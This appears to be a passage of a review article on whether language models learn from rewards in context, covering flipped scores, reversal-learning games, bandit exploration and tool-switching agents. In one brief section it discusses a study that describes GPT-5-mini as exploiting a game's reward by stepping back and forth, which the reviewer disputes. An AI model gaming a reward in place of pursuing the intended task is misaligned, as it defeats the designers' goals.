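With true scores, the model repeated the best program slightly more often than the worst. Flipping a program's score raised the repeat rate by 0.5 points for the worst program and lowered it by 1.4 points for the best. This reversed their order, but the model also repeated the worst program more often than the best when there were no scores. A true score seems to give the best program a small advantage, which a flipped score removes.

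Results with random scores also suggest that the model didn't treat a low score as a reason to avoid a program. When Kwon and colleagues flipped all ten scores, the model repeated the best program 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.0% when all ten were random. If the model were avoiding low-scored programs, it should have repeated the best one less often with flipped scores than with random ones. In the banking task, too, inverting the messages mostly removed the benefit of true feedback, and the model didn't learn the opposite lesson.

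If the 500 programs cover all exercises together, the rates of 3.0% and 1.6% correspond to 15 and 8 programs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's appendix also gives 2.4% where the main text has 1.6%, which would reduce the effect of flipping from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Position matters more than the score

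Moving the best program to the end of the prompt raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix), although the program and its score stayed the same. This increase is about seven times the largest change from flipping one score. Order would not affect a bandit algorithm that only averages past rewards. Adding five more copies of the best program raised the replay rate to 22.8%.

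Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the model imitates its prompt. That is probably right, but simple copying doesn't explain the results for the worst program. Its replay rate was 3.2% when it came at the end of the prompt and 3.5% when the prompt included five extra copies of it. A model that only copied would repeat recent or frequent programs whatever their quality, but this one mostly repeated those that were also good.

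The model may have recognised the good programs by their scores or by reading the code. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the last program in the prompt was always shown with its true score. An easy test would be to put the best program last with a score of zero. If its replay rate stayed near 13%, the score would be irrelevant, but if the rate fell to about 3%, the score would matter much more than the other experiments suggest.

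With no past programs in the prompt, 16.3% of the model's new programs matched one of the ten past programs, because the model tends to find the same solutions again. With the ten programs and their true scores in the prompt, 30.5% did. Setting every score to zero lowered this only to about 27%, whereas a bandit algorithm that explores would respond to ten zeros by trying something new. Telling the model not to imitate the repeated failures and to try a meaningfully different direction also had little effect, leaving the rate at about 30%. Replacing the programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered it to about 12%.

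### Judging an attempt without its score

One objection to the whole experiment is that a language model can assess whether a program works by reading it. When a working program scores zero, the sensible conclusion may be that the score is wrong.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model reads a program, is 95% sure that it is correct, and expects one score in ten to be wrong. A failing score should then lower its confidence to about 68%, so it should still prefer to reuse the program. In the two-button game, a button's colour is unrelated to its quality, so a model might start out 50% sure that a button is good. The same failing score should lower that confidence to 10%. The same reasoning could therefore lead a model to ignore flipped scores on programs and follow them on buttons.

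The wording of the programming prompt strengthens the objection. The prompt describes the numbers as "unit test success rates" and asks the model to return code, but never asks it to maximise a score. A flipped number is therefore a false statement about a program, and a model trying to write correct code has no reason to act on it. An instruction reader, in the sense used earlier, would ignore the flipped number.

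Kwon and colleagues partly concede this. They note that the model may be unable to use the scores, or may read them but follow its own preferences, and that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of their other results partly count against the objection. Without scores, the model repeated the worst program more often than the best, although a good judge of code should have done the opposite. With true scores, it repeated the best program more often, so the scores apparently gave it information it hadn't worked out or hadn't used. This evidence is limited because all ten programs may have failed in some exercises, in which case "best" and "worst" would mean very little.

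Experiments with damaged attempts support the same conclusion. The researchers took the programs stored during a full run and shuffled their lines, mixed them with lines from other programs, or inserted errors that stopped them from running. On MBPP+, the model's average score was 0.245 with the intact programs, between 0.242 and 0.251 with the damaged ones, and 0.122 with programs written for other exercises. If the model had been picking out sound programs and building on them, the damage should have lowered its score. Perhaps it repaired the errors, or perhaps the old programs help mainly by showing what kind of answer the exercise needs, much as Min and colleagues suggested for wrongly labelled examples.

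In ScienceWorld, attempts from a full run helped less than fresh, independent attempts: the average score was −42 with the former and −32 with the latter. This counts against the view that a run gradually accumulates better attempts to learn from. With attempts from a different task, the average was −43, about the same as with the run's own history, so the claim that old attempts must come from the same task holds only for programming.

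ScienceWorld also provides the best evidence against the objection about wording. Its prompt told the model to avoid repeating low-scoring behaviour and to imitate high-scoring behaviour, yet flipping the numerical scores made no visible difference. However, the text game also gave other signs of success, such as messages that an action worked, so the model didn't depend entirely on the scores.

The model in ScienceWorld had to give its next action without any explanation, and the programming prompts asked for code only. In a programming test reported only in the appendix, the model could write a short thought before its program, and it became much more selective about what it repeated. The replay rate of the best program rose from 3.0% to 5.7%, and that of the worst fell from 2.5% to 1.3%, so the gap grew from 0.5 points to 4.4. The model could be using the scores or checking the code, and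 a run with reasoning and flipped scores would show which.

The experiments also covered a limited range of model sizes. The open models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were mid-range. The researchers say models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. They measured replay in only one model. In tests with flipped labels on film reviews, small models ignored the flip and only much larger ones followed it, so the results for a 9-billion-parameter model may not carry over to today's strongest systems.

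### Acting without any visible reward

Even without a score, a model can judge the quality of an attempt and guess what the task is for. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), models move around small maps made of text characters. One map, Boat Race, is a circuit with arrow tiles that give a reward when the model enters them in the right direction. The designers want the model to complete laps, and a second, hidden score measures its progress.

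GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. Çağatan and Zhao describe the first behaviour as exploiting the reward, but the prompts in these runs contained only the map, the available moves and the model's last few positions and actions, so neither model could have learned from rewards. Stepping back and forth also earned less, averaging 9.4 points against 24.1 for the laps. Qwen more likely drove laps because it inferred the task from the arrows. The experiment did not reverse any rewards, but it shows why good performance with false scores is weak evidence about how a model uses scores when it can infer the task from the rest of the prompt.

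In a study with similar tasks, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) report in *PARL* that random rewards did prevent effective learning. They gave GPT-4o a growing history of up to 100 games of Blackjack and of two map games, Frozen Lake and Taxi. They replaced the true rewards with random ones to test whether the model was learning from the rewards or relying on what it already knew.

This seems to contradict the results for programming, but the random rewards differed. Kwon and colleagues drew theirs from the scores that had occurred, while Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger drew theirs with equal probability from all possible values. In Frozen Lake, the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, so drawing evenly gives about half of all steps a 1 and falsely marks many of them as reaching the goal. Such a record could mislead a model that would perform well with missing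 scores. The result shows that the rewards affected GPT-4o's choices, but not that it would have chosen losing moves if the rewards for wins and losses had been swapped.

### Why does the banking experiment seem to disagree?

Monea and colleagues conclude that reward drives learning, while Kwon and colleagues conclude that it barely matters, but their results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, models improved when feedback was missing or inverted, and they never reversed their choices. The main difference is how much true feedback helped. Compared with no feedback, it added 15 percentage points in Monea and colleagues' banking task and 19 in their CLINC150 task. In Kwon and colleagues' programming exercises, it added 1 to 4 points, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 13.

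The designs differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Classifying queries | Programming exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Task in each round | a new query | the same exercise |
| Feedback | a sentence of praise or criticism | a number |
| Instruction | use the feedback to make better predictions | return code |
| Past attempts in a prompt | up to about 1,000 | 5 to 10 |
| Main model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |

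The wording of the feedback probably explains part of the difference. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four grades from "failure" to "success", the model did about as well as before with true feedback, but it now did worse with flipped feedback than with true feedback. Even then, its performance didn't decline steadily over the attempts, as it would if the model were learning to fail.

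The instruction alone is a less convincing explanation, because the ScienceWorld prompt also told the model how to use its scores, and flipping the numerical scores had no visible effect there.

The number of past attempts may matter a lot. Ten scores contain little information, and a careful learner might reasonably give more weight to its own reading of the code. The prompts in the banking task could contain a hundred times as many verdicts. Kossen and colleagues similarly found that random labels hurt performance more in longer prompts. Nobody has yet repeated the programming experiment with hundreds of scored attempts.

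Repeating the same exercise also makes copying past attempts unusually effective. A model that copies a working program gets full marks again, and one that copies a nearly working program may fix it along the way. When the query is new, an old answer is usually wrong, so the model has to find a similar past query and decide whether to trust the label it gave. Feedback is more useful for that decision than for repeating the same exercise.

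The last difference is how well the model can judge its attempts without help. In the version of Monea and colleagues' task with meaningless labels, the model can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when only successful attempts went into the prompt, but it didn't improve without feedback. This fits the idea that scores matter most when a model can't judge for itself. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because without feedback the program couldn't remove failures from the prompt, and a model that merely imitates would also have learned nothing from a record of mostly random guesses.

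The experiment with unseen abstracts avoids that problem because all attempts can stay in the prompt and the model cannot check them. It would also make a good reversal test. If a tester gave high scores to the texts that share the fewest words with the real abstract, a model that learns from reward should move away from the paper's subject, while a model that imitates its own attempts or relies on its own idea of a good abstract should keep writing about the subject given in the title.

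## Do models switch when a different option starts to pay?

In a contingency reversal, a different option becomes the more rewarding one, but a high score is still good. Psychologists study this with probabilistic reversal learning, a task in which two options swap their reward probabilities without warning. Several groups have tried the task on language models.

Probabilistic reversal learning tests whether a model updates an old preference, but not whether it tracks the sign of the reward. For example, a model that treats −1 as 1 can still adapt perfectly when the odds swap in a game with rewards of 1 or 0. But it will stay with blue when reward negation changes blue's rewards from 1 to −1.

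### Staying after wins, shifting after losses

Two rates describe how a player responds to the latest result. Win-stay is the share of wins after which the player repeats the choice, and lose-shift is the share of losses after which the player switches.

If one option is always rewarded and the other never is, the first unrewarded choice shows that the rewards have reversed, so the best strategy is to stay with an option after every reward and shift after every unrewarded choice. In such a task, *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that humans shifted after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%.

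When payments are random, a loss may just be bad luck. Suppose a player is 95% sure that blue pays 80% of the time and green 20%, rather than the reverse. One loss on blue lowers this confidence to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%, so the player should switch only after the third loss in a row. A lose-shift rate well below 100% is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

How long a learner should take to switch also depends on what it thinks of the other option. Take a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 that values the old option at 0.8 and the other at 0.5. If the old option's pay rate falls to 0.2, its expected value changes as follows:

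after one trial: 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.62

after two trials: 0.62 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.62) = 0.494

The other option now looks better. But if the learner values the other option at only 0.2, the old option's expected value approaches 0.2 without falling below it. If the old option paid exactly 0.2 points each time, a learner that never explores would stay with it forever, even if the other now paid 0.8. With all-or-nothing payments, a run of losses can make the learner switch. Four losses in a row lower the old option's value from 0.8 to 0.19, and the first four results have a 41% chance of all being losses.

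### Two planets with changing odds

The most detailed test comes from Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. A space explorer chooses between planets E and V for 250 rounds, and each visit gains or loses 100 coins. The game has three hidden states:

- E wins 80% of the time and V 20%.
- Both win 50% of the time.
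- E wins 20% of the time and V 80%.

The state changes once the player has chosen the better planet in at least 7 of the last 10 rounds, or after 16 rounds at the latest. In the even state, the planet that was worse before counts as the better one. Under the fixed schedule, the states cycle in the order above. Under the random schedule, the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two.

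The prompt listed all past choices and results, included a warning that the better planet might change several times, and required a single-letter answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 games per schedule. In the table, perseveration is the number of rounds in a row that a player kept choosing the formerly better planet after a change. Regret is the sum of the differences in win probability between the better planet and the chosen one after a change, multiplied by 100.

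| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration | Regret | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
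| Humans | comparison data | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models chose the same planet again after more than 93% of wins. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to switch after a loss, but still stayed 76% to 79% of the time. They did move to the newly better planet, typically within three to seven rounds, while humans usually needed one.

DeepSeek chose the same planet again after about 96% of losses. Its rates of staying after wins and after losses differed by at most four percentage points, so the latest result made almost no difference to its next choice. Under the fixed schedule it won 84 rounds, while random choices would win 125 on average. Each choice of the worse planet adds 60 to the regret, so DeepSeek's regret of 812 means about 13.5 wrong choices in a state that lasts at most 16 rounds. A player who never changed planets would have had a regret of about 480, because each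 planet is better half the time. DeepSeek must therefore have changed planets occasionally, but often at the wrong moment.

Perseveration rose under the random schedule even as regret fell, and Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent. The way they define perseveration could also explain the result. Under the fixed schedule, the better planet switches from each uneven state to the next. Under the random schedule, it stays the same in about a quarter of uneven states, because the game can go from an uneven state to the even one and back. Staying with that planet is then correct, but the definition as printed still counts it as perseveration. This would raise perseveration and lower regret even if the models played the same way. DeepSeek's average perseveration of 27 rounds is also longer than any state can last, so the count must continue past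 the next change.

### Why did the models stay?

To find out what lay behind these choices, the researchers fitted an equation with separate learning rates for wins and losses. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both planets start at zero. A further parameter, β, determines how strongly the player favours the planet with the higher estimate:

P(E) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_E − Q_V)))

The table gives the fitted values for the fixed schedule. The last column shows how many losses in a row, calculated from the loss rates, would bring a planet's estimate from 0.8 to below zero.

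| Player | Learning rate for wins | Learning rate for losses | β | Losses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1 |

DeepSeek's imbalance resembles the one Schubert and colleagues found in older models. Gemini apparently learned equally from wins and losses but more consistently chose whichever planet it rated higher. If one planet's estimate is 0.2 higher than the other's, the fitted equation gives an 82% chance that Gemini chooses it, compared with 57% for humans. So two models that both rarely switch after a loss can do so for different reasons.

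However, the explanation for Gemini depends on which equation is used. In a second version, each result also moves the other planet's estimate in the opposite direction, so a win on E counts partly as a loss on V. With this version, Gemini's learning rates are 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. Wang and colleagues caution against reading the parameters literally. A habit of repeating choices could also produce a low learning rate for losses, and neither equation includes such a habit. In Wang and colleagues' earlier game with fixed odds, early wins on the first planet chosen encouraged models to stay there.

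Changing the prompt could show whether earlier wins make the models slow to switch. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends comparing ways of managing an agent's memory and checking for failures caused by outdated context. In the planet game, a tester could delete all rounds before the latest change in rewards. If the model then switched quickly, the old record would be the likely cause of the delay.

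### Earlier tests of reversal

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested 16 models on a task in which the better of two arms gives a reward 80% of the time and the odds swap after trial 20. Each model was tested with up to three styles of prompt, for 44 combinations of model and prompt. Most tended to stay after wins and switch after losses, and 27 scored above the level that random choices reach only 5% of the time. Five scored below 50, less than the average for random choices, because they kept preferring the same arm after the swap.

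These scores are only a rough guide to good play. Li and colleagues compare how often a model chooses each arm with how often that arm gives a reward, so a player who always chooses the better arm loses points because that arm rewards only 80% of choices. The paper also gives no lose-shift rates, so we can't tell whether these older models switched more readily than those in the planet game.

In a second task, one arm always gives a reward, the other never does, and they swap every two trials. No model detected the pattern in 20 blocks. Most again stayed after wins and switched after losses. After each swap, a player using this strategy stays and loses, then switches and wins, just before the arms swap again. The player wins half the time, the same as by never changing arms or by tossing a coin, so total reward alone can't distinguish the three strategies.

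*LatentGym* (2026) includes a newer task with a similar pattern, in which the best of five buttons alternates between red and purple from one game to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the buttons from scratch in each game and did no better with a hint about the pattern than without one. A model may therefore learn which button is best now without learning when that will change.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on human choices from 160 experiments. In their game, two arms gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time, then swapped odds at trial 50. Over 32 runs, Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it never left the first arm, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama model reversed more clearly, even though Centaur was better at predicting the choices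 of a simulated learner in the same task.

A model can predict players' choices well and still fail to switch when rewards reverse, because most players usually repeat their last choice. If a player changes arms five times in 100 trials, a rule that always predicts a repeat is right about 95% of the time. A model that used the same rule to choose its own arms would never switch.

In *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur, chose the same arm in all 800 trials of a reversing bandit. The probability it gave that arm ranged from 0.56 to 0.93, but the program always took the most probable answer, so the choices never changed. If the program had sampled answers according to their probabilities, it could have chosen the other arm. Testers should therefore record the probabilities as well as the choices.

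Some of the other small models adapted well to reversals. Hou tested several that choose one option from a list without writing any text. Intern-Decision chose the newly better arm in 42% of the first five trials after a reversal and in 91% of trials 15 to 19. Its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached only 55% in those later trials. Intern-Decision's extra decision-making training probably helped, though the two models also used different methods to select an answer.

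### Reversing a whole rule after one mistake

A player can also treat a loss as a sign that the whole rule has changed, instead of relearning each option's value. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested for this with four made-up words. The player answered "left" or "right" to each word, earning $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The correct answers for all four words sometimes flipped at once, without warning. After one mistake, a player who understands this can answer the other three words correctly without seeing new results for them.

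The researchers counted a session as showing this kind of inference if the model did significantly better than guessing on the trial after its first mistake. In these sessions, accuracy on that trial was about 80%, compared with over 90% for humans. Because the researchers selected the sessions for high accuracy on that trial, the share of sessions that met the standard is more informative than the 80% figure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, met it in 16.2% of sessions, and larger models did so more often. After fine-tuning on similar sequences, the share rose to 76.1%.

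Most of the untrained models relearned the answers word by word, as a simple reinforcement learner would. The faster players show that quick reversal doesn't require a high learning rate. They may have learned that there are two rules and used the mistake to work out which one applied.

### Gradual change and explicit reasoning

Payoffs can also drift instead of swapping at once. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four arms with average rewards that started at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In each round, every average moved 1.6% of the way toward 50 and also changed by a random amount. Without the random changes, the gap between the best and worst arms would shrink from 60 points to about 26 after 50 rounds, so early results soon become a poor guide to later rewards.

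Over 300 rounds, models that answered directly built up regret much faster than humans did. Asking models to write out their reasoning, or using models designed for reasoning, reduced regret substantially and in some cases brought it close to the human level. In the planet game, the models had to answer with one letter, which may partly explain their tendency not to switch. A version of the game that allows written reasoning would test this.

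Reasoning did not remove all the differences. The models' tendency to choose the arm with the best results so far peaked around round 50, which suggests that they committed too early. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a weight for how much uncertainty about an arm adds to its appeal. This weight was negative for every language model, although less so with reasoning, so the models tended to avoid arms they knew little about. Avoiding these arms makes it harder to discover that an abandoned one has become good again.

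### When an agent's tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested the problem in a more practical setting. An agent received scheduling tasks and three groups of tools that all did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The group that worked changed without notice during a 90-turn session.

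To separate the effect of a change from ordinary errors, Ye saved each session at the same point and continued it in several ways. In one, the same tools kept working. In another, those tools stopped working and a group that had worked earlier started working again. In a third, a group that had never worked started working instead. The table shows how often the agent called no working tool in the turns after the first branch.

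| Model | No change | Back to an earlier group | To a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |

All four models had the most trouble with a group that had never worked before. Their record contained only failures for that group, but both successes and failures for a group that had worked earlier.

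GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its tasks after a change to a new group, although only a quarter of its calls went to working tools. It often called several groups in the same turn. This is a sensible way to finish a task if failed calls carry little penalty, but it isn't a full switch to the rewarded option. A player in a bandit task couldn't do this, because it can choose only one arm per round.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and to change groups after a failure, a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. Ye measured its effect by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to working tools after each change. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 on this measure without the instruction and 0.86 with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely changed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently act on failures but often didn't unless told to.

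### What this predicts for negated rewards

The planet game suggests what would happen if someone negated the rewards in the two-button bandit. Suppose that a win gives 1 and a loss gives −1, and that a model presses the same button again after 95% of wins and switches after 22% of losses, roughly like Gemini and GPT-5.2. If the last recorded result is a win on blue, the model presses blue again with probability 0.95. Negating the rewards turns that win into a loss, which lowers the probability to 0.78, so the model would still usually press blue.

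If the same model plays many rounds, its choices do reverse. With the ordinary odds of 0.7 and 0.3, it eventually presses blue in about 63% of rounds, and with negated rewards in about 37%. A test of a single choice and a test of a long game could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model with DeepSeek-V3.2's rates would show almost no effect in either test.

This calculation assumes that only the latest result matters, so it probably underestimates models that use the whole record. If the odds change after 50 ordinary rounds, all of blue's old wins stay in the prompt. Negating the record turns those wins into losses, which gives a model that uses the whole record a much stronger reason to leave blue. Slow switching in the planet game is therefore only weak evidence that a model would also fail when the record is negated.

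If the original game gives rewards of 1 or 0, the negated game gives −1 or 0, so the model never sees a positive reward. A model that repeats a choice only after a positive reward might treat both results as losses and leave each button equally often, ending up with no preference. Using 1 and −1 avoids this problem because the negated game then includes positive rewards too.

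## Can poor exploration and repetition explain a failure to reverse?

A model may fail to reverse because it never discovers that another option now gives a higher reward. It may also repeat an action because that action appears so often in the record of past choices. Either problem can make a model look as if it ignores rewards, so a tester has to rule out both before concluding that it does.

### One rule, two verdicts

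Suppose a model always presses blue first, changes buttons after every zero, and stays for good with the first button that gives it a point. If blue pays with probability 0.7 and green with probability 0.3, the model settles on blue in 89% of games:

P(blue) = 0.7 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.89

The denominator allows for games in which both buttons fail and the model comes back to blue. Now suppose the tester flips every reward from round 1, which has the same effect as swapping the odds. The share of games that end on blue becomes

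P(blue) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.38

In those 38% of games, the model keeps pressing blue although green gives a point more than twice as often. A tester who saw one such game would conclude that the model ignores reward, but would count the same behaviour as a success in the ordinary version. In both versions, the model responds to reward, but only to the first point it receives.

If no reward is ever zero, the rule never reverses its choice. After pressing blue once, the model stays with it whether blue gives 7 points and green 3, or the reverse.

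The tester can remove most of this ambiguity with forced samples, pressing each button ten times before letting the model choose. The better button will then have the higher average reward 95% of the time and the lower average 2% of the time, so even a model that never explores will usually pick it in both versions of the game.

A fixed record also removes the effect of luck, but it has to include both buttons. If the model pressed only blue from round 1 onward, its record contains 50 presses of blue and none of green. Flipping those scores lowers blue's average but gives the model no information about green.

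### Runs that never return to the best button

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the founding study of exploration by language models. Most of their games lasted 100 rounds. Their 32 prompt designs varied whether the model pressed buttons or chose advertisements, and whether it named one option or gave a probability for each.

They counted "suffix failures", runs in which the model never chooses the best button again after a given round. Such a run can't recover, because the model gets no new results from the button it has dropped. The table shows some results for the hard five-button task, with ten runs for each GPT-4 prompt. Rewards are scaled so that always pressing the best button earns 1 on average and always pressing another earns 0.

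| Player | Runs without the best button in the second half | Rounds on the button with the best average so far | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more than Thompson sampling in the median run, although half its runs had abandoned the best button. Some runs found that button almost at once and stayed with it, while others hardly tried it. Over 100 rounds, the rewards from the lucky runs obscure the failures of the others. When the researchers extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs had a suffix failure and the average reward fell clearly behind.

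The greedy algorithm has this problem by design. It starts by pressing each of the five buttons once. The best button has a 40% chance of giving no reward on that press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four gives a reward. Both happen in 35% of games, and the algorithm then never presses the best button again.

However, greedy choice doesn't explain GPT-4's behaviour with the basic prompt. The model chose the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds. It almost never pressed its least-used button, so exploration doesn't explain the other rounds either. When the prompt listed each button's average, GPT-4 chose the button with the best one in 99% of rounds. It apparently followed the averages when the prompt gave them, and did something else when it had to work them out from a list of results. If so, reversing the scores would probably have changed its choice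 when the prompt gave averages, but might not have when it gave a list of results.

The only configuration that explored reliably combined GPT-4 with a hint about exploration, a summary of the record, and repeated instructions to reason before answering. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds, 3% had a suffix failure. The rate was 12% when the same prompt gave the raw record instead of a summary.

With two other prompts that called for probabilities, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures by pressing all the buttons about equally often. It therefore had no preference to reverse.

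### Using evidence and gathering it

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 ready-made records and asked for one choice, but its results depended so much on where the records came from that they couldn't tell it apart from standard algorithms. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) extends this approach. Each record lists the same number of results for each of five buttons, and the model has to name the button with the highest average. The model doesn't need to explore, and no button appears more often than another.

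GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did poorly, especially with long records and small differences between the buttons, so poor exploration was not their only problem. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, gave the right answer every time. It would almost certainly change its answer if someone flipped all the scores in a record, because the flipped record is just another list of zeros and ones, but Harris and Slivkins didn't test this. Their prompt also asked for the highest average, so a correct answer shows that the model can compare the buttons, but not that it would do so unasked.

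Contextual bandits were harder. In a small task with two buttons and two on-screen numbers that affected the buttons' rewards, the GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 improved greatly when it could run Python code. In a task with text descriptions and a more complicated reward rule, a simple linear regression found the best action about 70% of the time, more often than any language model did, with or without such help. A model might therefore reverse its choice perfectly between two buttons but fail in a richer task because it can't work out from past results which action is best.

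In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used one game to measure both how players gather evidence and how they use it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player samples buttons without reward for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one.

The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. If, for example, a perfect judge who saw a model's samples would succeed in 60% and the model itself succeeds in 45%, the model loses 7.8 percentage points through its choice of samples and 15 through its use of them. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from how models used their samples by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from how they chose them by only 3.0. Some models used their samples at least as well as humans, but all of them chose worse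 samples.

This suggests that reasoning should help more with a fixed record than in live play, where the model also has to collect the results. But in this game, a model can lose points by spreading its samples too widely rather than by exploring too little, because the best strategy is to keep testing whichever available button seems most likely to be the unusual one.

### How a first choice becomes a fixed choice

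In the two-planet game that Wang and colleagues used to study rigid choices, models had to collect their own results. When both planets paid equally often, the models tended to start with Planet X, which the prompt listed first, and often developed a lasting preference for it. After a warm-up period, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 visited only one planet in about two-thirds of games, and GPT-4.1 did so in 33% to 43% of games.

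Averaging over games hides this repetition. At one setting, DeepSeek made 50% of its visits to each planet, like an unbiased player, but the standard deviation of that share between games was 0.45, compared with 0.18 for humans. The maximum is about 0.5, when a player visits only X in half the games and only Y in the rest.

The simple rule from the start of this section, with X in place of blue, predicts results surprisingly close to those observed in settings with little randomness.

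| Quantity | The rule predicts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to X when both planets pay 25% | 57% | 50% to 61% |
| Switches after a failure in that game | 4% | 3% to 9% |
| Visits to X when X pays 75% and Y 25% | 92% | 95% to 98% |
| Switches after a failure in that game | 2% | 1% to 10% |
| Visits to X when X pays 25% and Y 75% | 31% | not tested |

The match doesn't prove that the models follow this rule. Wang and colleagues' explanation, slow learning combined with a strong preference for the higher estimate, can produce similar numbers. The rule also predicts that nearly all games end on a single planet, and the models were less extreme. But the rule shows how a model can switch after only a few percent of failures and still have chosen its planet because of a reward.

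The last row gives the prediction for the missing reversal test. A model that follows the rule would usually switch to Y after a swap, but would get stuck on X in nearly a third of games, so a test with only a few games could miss the reversal.

Making the answers more random is a poor remedy. At the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 switched after 51% of failures in the unequal game, but also after 32% of wins. Its visits to the better planet fell from 98% to 65%, and about 2% of its answers were invalid.

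GPT-5 also settles on one option early, according to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In each of 50 rounds, an agent passed an arithmetic question to one of two partner agents. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave each partner's past performance and the number of questions it had received. Across 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose the same partner almost every time, often the worse one. UCB mostly settled on the better partner.

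Picking the worse partner is a minor mistake, since it means only five fewer correct answers over 50 rounds. The models also could not have been sure which partner was better, because even after 25 questions to each, the better one would have the higher success rate only about 72% of the time. The evidence of poor exploration is instead that the models committed to a partner within the first few rounds, when they had little information about either.

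GPT-5-mini's perfect score on ready-made records and GPT-5's early commitment are what we would expect from models that can compare averages well but seldom collect the data for a fair comparison. However, nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model.

Models can also commit early in tasks other than bandits. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a task in which a model searches for the highest point of a hidden function. Qwen2.5-7B often settled on a small peak and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

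### When an option's name matters more than its reward

Colours and letters give a model little reason to prefer one option, but more meaningful names can keep it on a bad option even when it would otherwise explore. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models games with three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. In one version, they named the options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" to match the payoffs. In another, they swapped "Highest" and "Lowest".

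Regret was scored from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. In a clothing recommendation task without random noise, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.00 with the true names and 1.00 with the swapped ones, so it must have chosen "Highest" practically every time in both versions. This is an extreme form of the worked case, because the same behaviour gives a perfect score in one version and the worst possible score in the other. Qwen3-32B scored 0.01 and 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, scoring 0.15 and 0.22.

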